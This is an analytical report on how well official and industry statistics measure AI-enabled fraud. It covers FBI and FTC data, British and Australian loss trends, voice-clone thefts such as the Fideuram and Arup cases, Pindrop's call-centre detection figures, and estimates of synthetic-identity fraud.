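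In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The romance row includes "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related distress scams in 2025, less than 0.1% of all losses reported to the centre.

The FBI classes a complaint as "AI Related" if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million of investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI in a complaint does not confirm that the fraudster used it.

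A victim who exchanged messages with a stranger for three months has no way of knowing whether a language model wrote the stranger's messages. The FBI thinks, with good reason, that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. Workers in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied there used ChatGPT daily. If those compounds are typical, most of the investment fraud that involved a generative model never received the FBI's AI label.

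Victims can also mention AI in a complaint when the criminal used none. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally mention it, even if the fraudster used only a template website and a spreadsheet. So might someone who assumes that an odd voice on the phone was cloned, or who asked a chatbot for advice after the theft. The problem is probably worst for investment fraud, because fake AI investments are common, and investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses.

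The $893 million is therefore not a reliable minimum. The count of complaints involving AI could be far too low, but it also includes some that involve no AI. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure the harm AI caused, because a scammer who uses ChatGPT to correct his spelling might have taken the same money without it.

Scaling the figure up does not solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's data for unreported crimes and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is about seven times the FBI figure, nearly the same multiple as for online crime as a whole. Multiplying by seven assumes that victims who would mention AI are as likely to report a crime as other victims, and it also multiplies any mislabelled complaints.

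The AI-related complaints involve larger losses. The average was about $145,000 for an AI-related investment complaint, against $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI may help criminals take more from each victim, or people who lose more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

The AI-related figures for each type of crime also don't add up to the headline totals, though they should, because the FBI assigns each complaint a single type. They sum to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which is 8,868 complaints and about $95 million short. The shares in the table are therefore best read as approximate.

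The label is still too new to show a trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses in labelled complaints, and there were no such losses in 2024, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. AI could have contributed more, but only through complaints that don't mention it.

### Different trends in the United States and Australia

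The longer American series have risen far more steeply than the British one. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and by 21 to 33 per cent in each year since. Growth has therefore slowed in percentage terms since generative models arrived, but the two largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025. Neither measure shows what losses would have been without the models.

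The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports, which showed about $16 billion of losses in 2025, roughly 25 per cent more than in 2024. According to testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026), losses have risen by nearly 430 per cent since 2020, largely because many more people report losing $100,000 or more. Adding the FTC and FBI totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC takes in reports from law enforcement and other bodies, and a victim may complain to both agencies.

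Impostor scams are the FTC fraud category that most closely matches voice cloning. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but reported losses to fraud as a whole grew much faster. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion. Losses to scams that started on social media grew faster still, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which compares 2025 with 2020. Platforms' reach and advertising systems would have mattered during that period even without generated text.

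Losses to impersonation fraud are rising in the United States and falling in Britain. Reported American losses to government impersonators rose from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, and losses to business impersonators also rose. In Britain, losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18 per cent. Fraudsters in both countries can use much the same generative models, so much of the difference must come from other things, such as how payments work, what banks check and who reports fraud.

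Losses in Australia followed a third pattern. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports from five sources, including banks and police, and removes duplicates where it can. Combined losses reached A$3.1 billion in 2022, fell to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, then rose by 7.8 per cent to A$2.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 total was still 30 per cent below the 2022 peak, even though generative models became much better, cheaper and more widely used over that period.

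The trends by scam type in Australia are almost the reverse of Britain's. Investment and romance losses each fell by 11 per cent in 2025, while payment redirection losses rose by 9 per cent. If generative models mainly determined which scams grew, the trends should be more similar in two countries with the same models. But some of the Australian fall may be due to how losses were classified, because losses in the "other" category rose by half, to A$872 million.

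Australians also made 20 per cent fewer reports in 2025 to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service. The centre suggests that AI may have made scams harder to recognise and therefore to report. It also suggests that better blocking of calls and texts may have kept scams from reaching people, that victims now have more places to report, and that some are tired of reporting. The fall in reports is therefore compatible both with AI making fraud worse and with defenders reducing it.

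A population survey is useful here because it does not depend on people to report scams. The centre cites an Australian Bureau of Statistics estimate that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. More than half of the fall was in phishing, messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other details. This supports the view that blocking had some effect, at least on scams sent in bulk.

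Much of that blocking is routine. Australian telecoms companies blocked 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025. Commonwealth Bank and the telecoms company TPG also used generative AI bots from a firm called Apate.AI to keep scammers talking and extract information from them. TPG's trial took up a total of seven months of scammers' time. Nobody has converted that time into an estimate of losses avoided, and any effect would be hard to detect in a national total.

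The centre estimates that removing scam websites avoided A$89.4 million in losses, based on the average loss people reported for each reported site. Like any figure for prevented fraud, this is an estimate of something that did not happen. It assumes that a removed site would have gone on to take an average sum and that the criminals did not open another.

The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* reports Scamwatch losses of A$76.7 million for January to March 2026, 17 per cent less than a year earlier. The centre warns against drawing strong conclusions from one quarter. In 2025, a few very large losses produced peaks in January and July.

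### Other reasons the totals change

Refunds affect both how much fraud occurs and how much of it victims report. British victims of purchase scams got back 57 per cent of their losses in 2022 and 78 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, recorded cases rose from 117,170 to 175,809. Some of that increase may be extra reporting, because the average case involves only £671 and a customer who expects a refund has more reason to report a loss of that size. Refunds also give banks a reason to block more scams, which would lower losses, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

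Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules for authorised push payment (APP) fraud do not cover international payments. APP losses through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. Criminals may have shifted towards payments that banks need not refund, although the rise began in 2024 and the rules did not take effect until that October.

Checks on the payee's name also affect the figures. They hinder redirection scams much more than investment scams, which fits the British pattern. Australian banks were still introducing their version in 2025, and 18 per cent of customer-owned banks had not finished by the end of the year, which may partly explain why redirection losses rose there. A researcher who ignored payee checks might conclude from the British figures that generative models help investment scammers and hinder impersonators.

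Cryptocurrency gives criminals a quick way to take large sums that banks cannot easily recall. It was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total, and accounted for about half of the increase that year. In Scamwatch's data, it overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the highest losses. Scammers can steal more without persuading more people if each victim can send more. Regulation can reduce losses by limiting how much victims can send. Australia has imposed a A$5,000 limit on cash deposits at cryptocurrency machines, while American losses through such machines rose by 58 per cent in 2025, to $389 million. British bank data may miss some of the money lost through cryptocurrency, because victims can transfer savings to their own account at an exchange and then send the coins to a criminal.

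Totals also depend on who supplies the reports. The FTC's fraud database gained 70 data sources during 2025, according to the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to about 3 million that year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). New contributors could explain some of that rise without any new fraud. The Australian bank data have a similar weakness, because the exchange that supplies them no longer discloses which banks contribute. Losses reported to Australia's investment regulator rose by 45 per cent in 2025, which the centre thinks may be due to a simpler online form and one case with many overseas victims.

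Long delays between a scam and its discovery also make the timing of recorded losses unreliable. UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. If someone began sending money to a fake trading platform in early 2022 and discovered the fraud in 2025, the whole loss would appear in the 2025 figures, although the scam began before ChatGPT existed. Money sent to investment scammers in 2025 will likewise keep appearing in the statistics for years.

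## Voice-clone fraud: documented cases and call counts

National fraud statistics rarely show which tools criminals used. Journalists and prosecutors have reconstructed a few thefts in enough detail to suggest what a cloned voice contributed, and a company that screens phone calls has counted how often it detects synthetic speech.

### Fideuram, February 2026

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to send about €95 million abroad. Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. The theft became public in September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reconstructed it. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) follows that reconstruction.

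The chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers to secure a financial deal abroad and said technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. Then a man phoned and offered to act as intermediary. He said he was Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and Molesini told his finance director to pay. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the money left within a few hours, mostly for China and Hong Kong.

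The fraudsters cloned the voice of a second person, not the man who supposedly gave the order. The cloned call seemed to confirm that man's message, so it took the place of an independent check. Without AI, criminals can fake a WhatsApp profile or an email, but imitating an acquaintance on the phone is much harder. The story also had to be plausible for the bank, Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion. Il Post notes that a transfer of nearly €100 million was normal for such a deal. Finding out whom Molesini trusted and how the group moved its money may have taken more work than making the clone.

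The finance director paid on the chairman's instruction. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out that nobody had to break into a computer. Calling Messina or Nastasi on a number the bank already had would have exposed the fraud, however good the clone was.

Fideuram's internal controls flagged the fraud only after the money had left. A bank in China then blocked more than €40 million and returned it, and prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank. The fraudsters had already converted at least €36 million into cryptocurrency. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million, which leaves about €6 million unaccounted for. A later report, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), gives €59 million, which would account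 for the difference. On either figure, Fideuram recovered more than half of the stolen money, through ordinary alerts between banks and a criminal investigation. None of these reports attributes any of the recovery to generative AI.

The evidence that software produced the lawyer's voice is reasonable but incomplete. Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The press accounts don't mention a recording of the call or a forensic test of one, so a talented mimic could have made it. Milan prosecutors have one suspect. They are also investigating two other frauds in which, according to il Giornale, criminals used cloned voices against banks. In one, a manager authorised payments of about €24 million in May 2026. Investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller bank lost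 about €2 million. Investigators have not linked the three cases.

Thefts this large can distort an annual total. The €95 million (about $108 million) is more than three times the total Americans reported losing in 2025 to business email compromise that the FBI labelled AI-related. But large impersonation frauds are not new. Il Giornale compares the Fideuram case with earlier thefts from Italian companies, including €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and treats the cloned voice as the new element.

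### Arup's video call in Hong Kong

The best-known deepfake fraud involved video as well as sound. In a case that became public in February 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong became suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request, according to Il Post. The other faces and voices on the call also matched the employee's coworkers, according to Jagtiani and colleagues, and by the time anyone noticed the fraud, the money could not be recovered.

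Of the cases here, the Arup case is the clearest sign that synthetic media changed the outcome. The employee doubted the written request but paid after the call, so the message alone would probably have failed. The employee's account should be treated with some caution, because someone who has just sent criminals a large sum has good reason to stress how convincing they were.

The Arup employee rightly distrusted the message but then accepted confirmation in a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged. Phoning the chief financial officer directly would have been a real check. The evidence of AI use is stronger than in the Fideuram case, because Arup has confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images.

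Accounts of the case nevertheless disagree about the loss and the victim. The usual figure for the loss is US$25 million, but Jagtiani and colleagues put it at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or US$3.2 million, citing a CNN article with "$25 million" in its headline. They seem to have confused the two currencies and so understated the loss by a factor of about eight. Il Post describes the victim as a financial institution.

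Jagtiani and colleagues also describe a fraud in the United Arab Emirates in which a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after hearing what he took to be the voice of an executive he had spoken to before. Forbes reported the case in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Criminals could already use cloned voices for very large thefts then, so a few large recent cases do not establish that such thefts have become more common.

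### The Italian defence minister

In early 2025 a gang used a fake voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, to target some of the country's richest business owners. The callers asked for money to ransom journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* reports that Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter, paid nearly €1 million, and that the gang allegedly asked him for another million. Investigators found the money in the Dutch bank accounts of two suspects, who may have been working for someone else. Prosecutors later returned almost all of it to Moratti.

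The voice made a strange request sound like official state business, and the secrecy of the ransom gave Moratti a reason not to discuss it. He was spending his own money, so no finance department had to approve the payment. He did not make the obvious check, which was to call the ministry.

ANSA names seven other people or families as alleged victims, but does not report that any of them paid. If none did, the cloned voice worked on one target in eight, or a smaller share if the gang tried others. At €1 million per success, that would still be a good return. Investigators say AI generated the voice, but ANSA does not explain how they established this.

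### Why incident databases are poor measures of frequency

Public databases of harm involving AI collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database takes submissions that link to published reports, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. Both count events from published reports, so their totals depend on what journalists learn and choose to cover.

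A simple count of entries in the OECD's monitor gives a year of fraud across Europe the same weight as a single phone call. One entry, *AI-Driven Payment Fraud Causes Major Financial Losses in Europe*, attributes nearly €1.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024 to "AI-powered fraud schemes". It gives no breakdown by technique, so readers can't separate cloned voices from ordinary forged payment orders. An AI model wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the event qualifies, and that explanation calls AI's role "pivotal". The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

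Publication dates are also a poor guide to when attacks happened. Seven months passed between the Fideuram theft and the first press report, and il Giornale described the two other Milan investigations the next day. A chart of incidents by publication date would show three voice-clone attacks on Italian banks in one week of September, although at least two of them happened in February and May. Coverage is uneven too, because banks can keep losses quiet, while a case involving a famous minister and a football president attracts coverage. A pensioner who loses €2,000 to a clone of a grandson's voice will rarely make the news, and someone who recognises the trick and hangs up almost never will.

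The databases are still useful for studying methods, since even a biased collection of cases can reveal a new kind of scam. To estimate frequency, a researcher needs a known number of calls and a consistent way of checking them.

### Synthetic voices in calls to banks and shops

Pindrop, an American company that sells caller authentication and deepfake detection to call centres, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) describes 130 million calls that the company's detector analysed in 2024. Pindrop looks for criminals who call a company's customer service line, often to take over a customer's account, so such a count would not include the thefts above, in which the fraudsters contacted their victims directly.

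Its broadest category is the "non-live" call, in which the detector finds either synthetic speech or a replayed recording.

| What Pindrop counted | 2024 figure | Out of | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls, full year | 0.94%, or about 1.2 million | 130 million calls | – |
| Non-live calls, fourth quarter | 2.11% | Calls in that quarter | 0.12% in the first quarter |
| Confirmed or suspected fraud | 1 in 599 | Calls to 79 customers | 1 in 756 in 2023 |
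| Fraud with a machine-generated voice | 0.90% | All confirmed fraud | – |
| "Deepfake attacks" | 7 a day | Apparently about 1.6 million calls a day | One every two days, a year earlier |

The last row is the source of Pindrop's headline claim that deepfake attacks rose by more than 1,300 per cent. Going from half an attack a day to seven is a fourteenfold increase. According to a footnote, the data cover more than 1.2 billion calls over two years, or about 1.6 million a day. If the attacks were counted across all those calls, seven a day is about one call in 235,000.

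The fraud figures give another estimate. If one call in 599 is fraudulent and 0.90 per cent of fraud involves a machine-generated voice, such fraud occurs in about one call in 66,500:

599 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 66,500

The two estimates differ because the figures come from different sets of customers and calls, but both are tiny.

Fraud using machine-generated voices also explains little of the 26 per cent rise in the overall call-centre fraud rate in 2024. Even if there had been no such fraud in 2023, the 2024 cases would account for only about 4 per cent of the rise. Criminals may have used generative models in ways that leave no trace in the audio, such as writing scripts, but Pindrop says stolen personal data played a large role in the rise.

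In the table, machine-generated voices made up 0.94 per cent of calls and 0.90 per cent of confirmed fraud, so a caller with a machine-generated voice was about as likely to be a confirmed fraudster as any other caller. The same was true in the fourth quarter, when the shares were 2.11 and 1.95 per cent. Pindrop acknowledges that many such calls are harmless. Some people use synthetic speech because of a disability or to protect their privacy, and a television in the background can trigger the replay alarm. These figures are a good reason not to treat every synthetic voice as an attack, but the comparison is rough. The fraud share covers only the part of a call that a human agent handles, so a bot that tests stolen details on the automated menu may never show up as confirmed fraud.

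Not every synthetic voice is a clone. At one large retailer, callers used the same script to demand refunds for missing parcels and took 10 to 20 seconds to answer each question. Pindrop concluded that the callers were probably people typing into text-to-speech software to hide their identity or overcome a language barrier. They didn't need to sound like a particular customer. Retailers had the highest fraud rate of any sector, at one call in 127, but each fraud usually cost them only $100 to $250.

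The definition of voice-clone fraud can change the count more than a year of growth does. In a separate sample of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls to nine financial institutions, Pindrop found "voice manipulation" in 952, or 23 per cent. That category includes clones, but also apps that change a speaker's pitch or accent, which can disguise a criminal's voice without copying the customer's.

Many criminals get past a call centre without changing their voices. In 2,490 fraud calls to ten institutions, they passed the security questions 53 per cent of the time on average, and 90 per cent of the time at one institution. A voice clone adds little where a bank identifies callers by their mother's maiden name, because criminals can already answer with stolen data. Clones matter more where the bank compares a caller's voice with a stored sample.

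### How better detection raises the count

A count of synthetic-voice calls depends on how well the software detects them as well as on how many are made. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 such calls in each of two years. Its software catches 150 in the first year and, after an upgrade, 600 in the second. The bank would report a 300 per cent rise even though the number of synthetic calls had stayed the same.

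Pindrop trained its detector on 120 speech-generation tools in 2023 and on 500 in 2024. The company presents this as an improvement in accuracy. It may well be, but then some of the growth in detected calls could come from the upgrade. Pindrop does not report what the new version would have found in the 2023 calls. Rerunning it on a stored sample of them would help separate the effect of the upgrade from any real increase in voice-clone calls.

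In the first quarter of 2024, Pindrop classed 0.12 per cent of calls as non-live, but the true share of synthetic calls could be higher or lower. Because such calls are rare, even a low false-alarm rate could inflate the figure. If the detector wrongly flagged one genuine call in a thousand, false alarms would account for most of the 0.12 per cent. The figure also leaves out any clones that fooled the detector.

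Pindrop's non-live calls include replayed recordings as well as synthetic voices. It reports that 0.33 per cent of calls were synthetic, but gives the period as the whole of 2024 in one place and the fourth quarter in another. If the fourth quarter is right, replayed recordings made up about five-sixths of that quarter's non-live calls, and most of the surge did not come from generative models.

### Pindrop's figures for 2025

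Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) claims that "AI fraud (or non-live fraud)" rose by 1,210 per cent in 2025, while other fraud rose by 195 per cent. It does not publish the number of cases or calls behind either percentage, so outsiders cannot use these figures to calculate AI's share of fraud.

A rough estimate is possible with the 2024 figures. A rise of 1,210 per cent multiplies a quantity by 13.1, and a rise of 195 per cent multiplies it by 2.95. If machine-generated voices began at 0.90 per cent of fraud, their new share would be:

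(0.90 × 13.1) ÷ (0.90 × 13.1 + 99.10 × 2.95) ≈ 4%

If the starting point is the fourth-quarter share of 1.95 per cent, AI voices would account for about 8 per cent of call-centre fraud. Either estimate would be a substantial change in one year, but human voices would still account for more than nine-tenths of the fraud. The near tripling of non-AI fraud is suspicious. British telephone banking losses fell by 53 per cent in the same year, although the countries and measures differ. New customers or wider monitoring could have inflated both of Pindrop's percentages.

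Pindrop reports a 330 per cent rise in AI fraud among retailers in two months, again without giving the starting number. In November 2025, non-live fraud rose by 56 per cent from the month before, while live fraud fell by 69 per cent. A retailer with 100 fraud calls in October, ten of them non-live, would have had about 16 non-live calls and 28 live ones in November, so its total would have fallen by more than half. The total could have risen only if non-live calls made up more than 55 per cent of fraud calls in October. Some criminals may have switched from human callers to machines, which would increase AI fraud without making retailers worse off.

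Pindrop's example from healthcare depends on an even looser definition. After installing Pindrop's software, one large American provider found that bots accounted for more than half of its fraud. Pindrop's researchers found no traces of text-to-speech in these calls, but inferred that the callers were bots from their "programming-style" commands and the speed of their responses. Automated dialling does not require a generative model, so these calls may count as bot calls but not as voice clones. Pindrop's page makes its claim about a single provider, whereas Biometric Update, a trade news site, writes that more than half of fraud attempts in healthcare contact centres now involve AI-generated elements.

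Pindrop sells deepfake detectors, so it profits when customers fear deepfakes. *The Year Trust Broke* ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, and Biometric Update reports that a large American insurer strengthened its defences with Pindrop's product after hearing about the Hong Kong theft. The numbers may still be accurate. Pindrop published the low shares for 2024 as well as the dramatic growth rates, and a company that monitors calls can see things no outsider can. But Pindrop also builds the detector, decides what counts as AI fraud and chooses which results to publish. For 2025, it published growth rates without the shares.

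### What banks and the US Treasury report

Banks could help check these figures, but their public statements tend to be warnings. The ABA Banking Journal (August 2026), published by the American Bankers Association, wrote that many banks could expect synthetic-voice attacks and that the practical question was how well they could tell genuine callers from generated ones. U.S. Bank warns business customers about deepfake audio and cites the FBI's new section on AI fraud as evidence of the threat. Most of the losses in that section come from investment fraud, so the section is weak evidence about cloned voices.

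FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, can collect better data through the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file when they suspect certain crimes. In November 2024 it issued an alert on deepfake fraud and asked banks to tag any related report "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD". FinCEN said in the alert that reports describing suspected deepfakes, especially forged identity documents, had increased since 2023, but it gave no number.

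A count of tagged reports would have some advantages over press coverage and Pindrop's data. It would include failed attempts and small banks, and it would not come from a company that sells a detector. To measure voice cloning, FinCEN would have to separate calls from forged documents, since the tag covers both. The count would also be based on banks' suspicions, which are sometimes wrong, and it would probably rise in the first few years because more staff had learned to use the tag.

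## Synthetic-identity fraud: estimates without a complaining victim

The forged documents that American banks report to FinCEN can help criminals open accounts in the names of people who do not exist. This kind of fraud is even harder to count than voice-clone fraud, because often nobody realises a crime has taken place. Published figures for the United States range from under $3 billion to more than $35 billion, partly because they measure different things.

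### How criminals build a synthetic identity

American synthetic identities often combine a child's real Social Security number with an invented name, according to *A victimless crime?* (2022), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Children rarely apply for credit, so lenders have no record that would contradict the invented name.

The criminal adds the name, a date of birth and an address, then applies for credit. The lender will probably refuse, but the application can prompt a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, to open a file on the invented person. This "thin" file contains almost nothing, like that of a student or a recent immigrant. The criminal next obtains a small loan or a card with a low limit and repays on time for months or years, then borrows to the limit on every account and disappears, as the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how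 synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* describes.

Some criminals then reuse the identity through "credit washing", in which they tell the credit bureau that an identity thief ran up the unpaid debt. If the bureau accepts the claim, credit scores no longer reflect the debt and the invented person can borrow again. According to the *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from TransUnion, an American credit bureau, the unpaid debt hidden from credit scores at consumers' request grew from $923 million at the end of 2024 to $2.2 billion a year later. Victims of identity theft use the same procedure, so only part of that sum is fraud.

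### Why lenders record the fraud as bad debt

A child whose Social Security number a criminal has used may not find out until adulthood. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably, then stopped paying and no longer answers the phone. A real borrower who has lost a job and moved away looks much the same. Unless someone investigates, the lender writes off the debt and records it as an ordinary credit loss.

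Rippleshot, a fraud-detection company, quotes a Federal Reserve white paper on how hard it is to tell whether a write-off came from fraud or from an ordinary failure to repay. The white paper also found that experts had no consistent way to identify synthetic identities. They did not agree on what to count either, so in 2021 the Federal Reserve published a common definition drawn up by a group of fraud specialists. It covers any invented person or business used for dishonest gain, including a fictitious applicant for government benefits. An estimate based on that definition should be larger than one that covers only bank loans.

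### How analysts estimate the total

Analysts can review defaulted accounts and label those that seem to belong to invented people. They might look for a borrower who stopped paying every lender in the same month, or who left no trace outside the credit file. CyberInsider reports a TransUnion finding that an identity with no relatives or vehicle records can be up to seven times more likely to be fraudulent. This is a useful warning sign, but weak evidence that any particular identity is fake. If one applicant in 1,000 is synthetic, and applicants with this warning sign are seven times as likely to be, then 993 out of every 1,000 applicants with the sign are still real.

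Another method is to match details across lenders. One Social Security number with three different names suggests fraud, as does one phone number on 40 unrelated applications. Matching can catch a synthetic identity before its loans default, but typing errors and shared family phones cause false matches, and the method misses criminals who never reuse details.

Credit bureaus can apply both methods to records from many lenders, then add up the credit available to suspected synthetic identities. TransUnion calls this sum "exposure" and includes car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. It does not publish the formula it uses.

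Other estimates measure losses. Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge* reports one from the Federal Reserve white paper. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) quotes a much larger one from FiVerity, which helps banks share information about fraud. Mitek, which sells identity checks, cites one from the research firm Datos Insights in *What is synthetic identity fraud*.

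| Source of estimate | Year | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve white paper | 2016 | $6bn | US lenders' losses |
| Quoted by the Boston Fed | 2020 | $20bn | Losses |
| FiVerity | 2023 | Over $35bn | Losses |
| Datos Insights | 2020 | $1.80bn | Losses on US unsecured credit |
| Datos Insights | 2025 | $2.94bn | Losses on US unsecured credit |
| TransUnion | End of 2021 | $2.0bn | Exposure on four types of US lending |
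| TransUnion | End of 2024 | $3.1bn | Exposure on four types of US lending |
| TransUnion | End of 2025 | $2.6bn | Exposure on four types of US lending |

FiVerity's estimate for 2023 is $35 billion, nearly 12 times TransUnion's $3.0 billion exposure for the same year. Some of the gap arises because TransUnion's figure covers a narrower range of loans, and its methods may also have missed some identities. But at the white paper's average write-off of $15,000, $35 billion would require about 2.3 million cases in a year, compared with the 400,000 implied by the white paper's total for 2016.

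The three largest estimates probably shouldn't be combined into a single series. Together they would show losses more than tripling between 2016 and 2020, before criminals had access to ChatGPT, but a change of method could account for much of that growth.

### Exposure, attempted fraud and losses

Suppose criminals apply for 1,000 credit cards in the names of invented people, each card with a $10,000 limit. The lender refuses 800 applications and approves 200. By the end of the year, 50 of the invented customers have borrowed to the limit and vanished, while the other 150 are still paying their bills.

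- Attempted fraud is $10 million, the value of all the applications.
- Exposure, if someone has identified all 200 accounts, is $2 million.
- The loss so far is $500,000.

Journalists and companies easily confuse these amounts. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reported that TransUnion originally put exposure at the end of 2024 at $3.3 billion, but CyberInsider wrote that synthetic identities had "cost" lenders that sum. Some of the credit may never become a loss, because a lender can close an account in time.

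Surveys of companies produce far larger sums. TransUnion (2025) asked 1,200 business leaders about fraud and calculated that their companies had lost the equivalent of $534 billion. A fifth of the leaders named synthetic identities as the most prominent cause. Because that fifth is a share of respondents rather than of losses, it doesn't show how much of the $534 billion was lost to synthetic identities.

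TransUnion's exposure series is the best guide to the trend because the same bureau has produced it every year. Exposure rose by about a third in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out. It then grew by about 11 per cent in 2023 and 3 per cent in 2024, and fell by 16 per cent in 2025. If generative models have made synthetic identities much more successful with American lenders, the series does not show it.

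The reported fall in 2025 is uncertain. TransUnion suggests that criminals may have moved to less prepared sectors that its figure leaves out, such as education, healthcare and telecoms. The newest synthetic identities are also the hardest to recognise, because they have not yet defaulted. TransUnion has since lowered its figure for 2024 from $3.3 billion to $3.1 billion, a revision two-fifths the size of the reported fall.

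### What generative models add

Opening an account online often involves photographing an identity document and recording a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces and runs a liveness check, which looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. Image generators can help a criminal forge the document and create a matching face that belongs to no real person. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds generated video into the check in place of the camera's video.

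These tools probably save labour. TransUnion writes that one person with generated identities and an AI agent to fill in forms can now run a loan fraud that once took ten people, but it gives no documented case. The slowest stage, building a credit history, still takes as long, because a criminal who wants an invented person to have a year of punctual payments has to wait a year and make them. One person could look after many more identities, but would need money to keep them all in good standing. A generated face also doesn't help where a lender only compares the applicant's details with a credit file.

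The supply of stolen data has grown at the same time. TransUnion counted 47 per cent more American data breaches in 2025 than in 2024, and 78 per cent of them exposed full Social Security numbers. A rise in synthetic identities could therefore come from more and better stolen data rather than better forgeries.

### What identity-check companies count

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (July 2026) gives deepfakes as a share of failed identity checks, an unusually clear denominator. The figure covers forged documents, still images and liveness videos. The company, which sells identity checks, also reports that attacks rose by 180 per cent in a year.

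The company detected deepfakes in one in 100 failed checks, which is a much lower rate than one in 100 of all checks. If 5 per cent of checks failed, it would have detected a deepfake in one check in 2,000. The company doesn't give the failure rate. Its figure also leaves out the deepfakes that passed, which are the ones that cause losses.

Deepfakes' share of failed checks can rise even if the number of attacks stays the same, because honest customers fail checks too, for example by submitting a blurred photograph. Suppose 10,000 checks fail and 100 of them involve deepfakes. If better software lets 5,000 of the honest customers through, deepfakes rise from 1 to 2 per cent of failures. The growth figure of 180 per cent is also uncertain. It means that attacks nearly tripled, but in the same press release the company's head of fraud says AI-generated attacks are "practically doubling" each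 year.

Not all deepfakes in these checks involve synthetic identities, since criminals can also use them to impersonate real customers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) reports that synthetic identities featured in 11 per cent of frauds in 2025, an eightfold rise in one year. That figure is a share of the frauds the company's clients reported, not of the 116 billion transactions it analysed.

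An eightfold rise is suspiciously large, especially since TransUnion's exposure figure fell in the same year. Labelling may explain part of it. In Latin America, synthetic identities made up 48 per cent of reported frauds, while "first-party" fraud, in which genuine customers cheat a company, made up less than 10 per cent. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, first-party fraud made up 52 per cent. Fraud may really differ that much between regions, but a borrower who never repays could be counted in either category, depending on whether anyone checks that the borrower exists.

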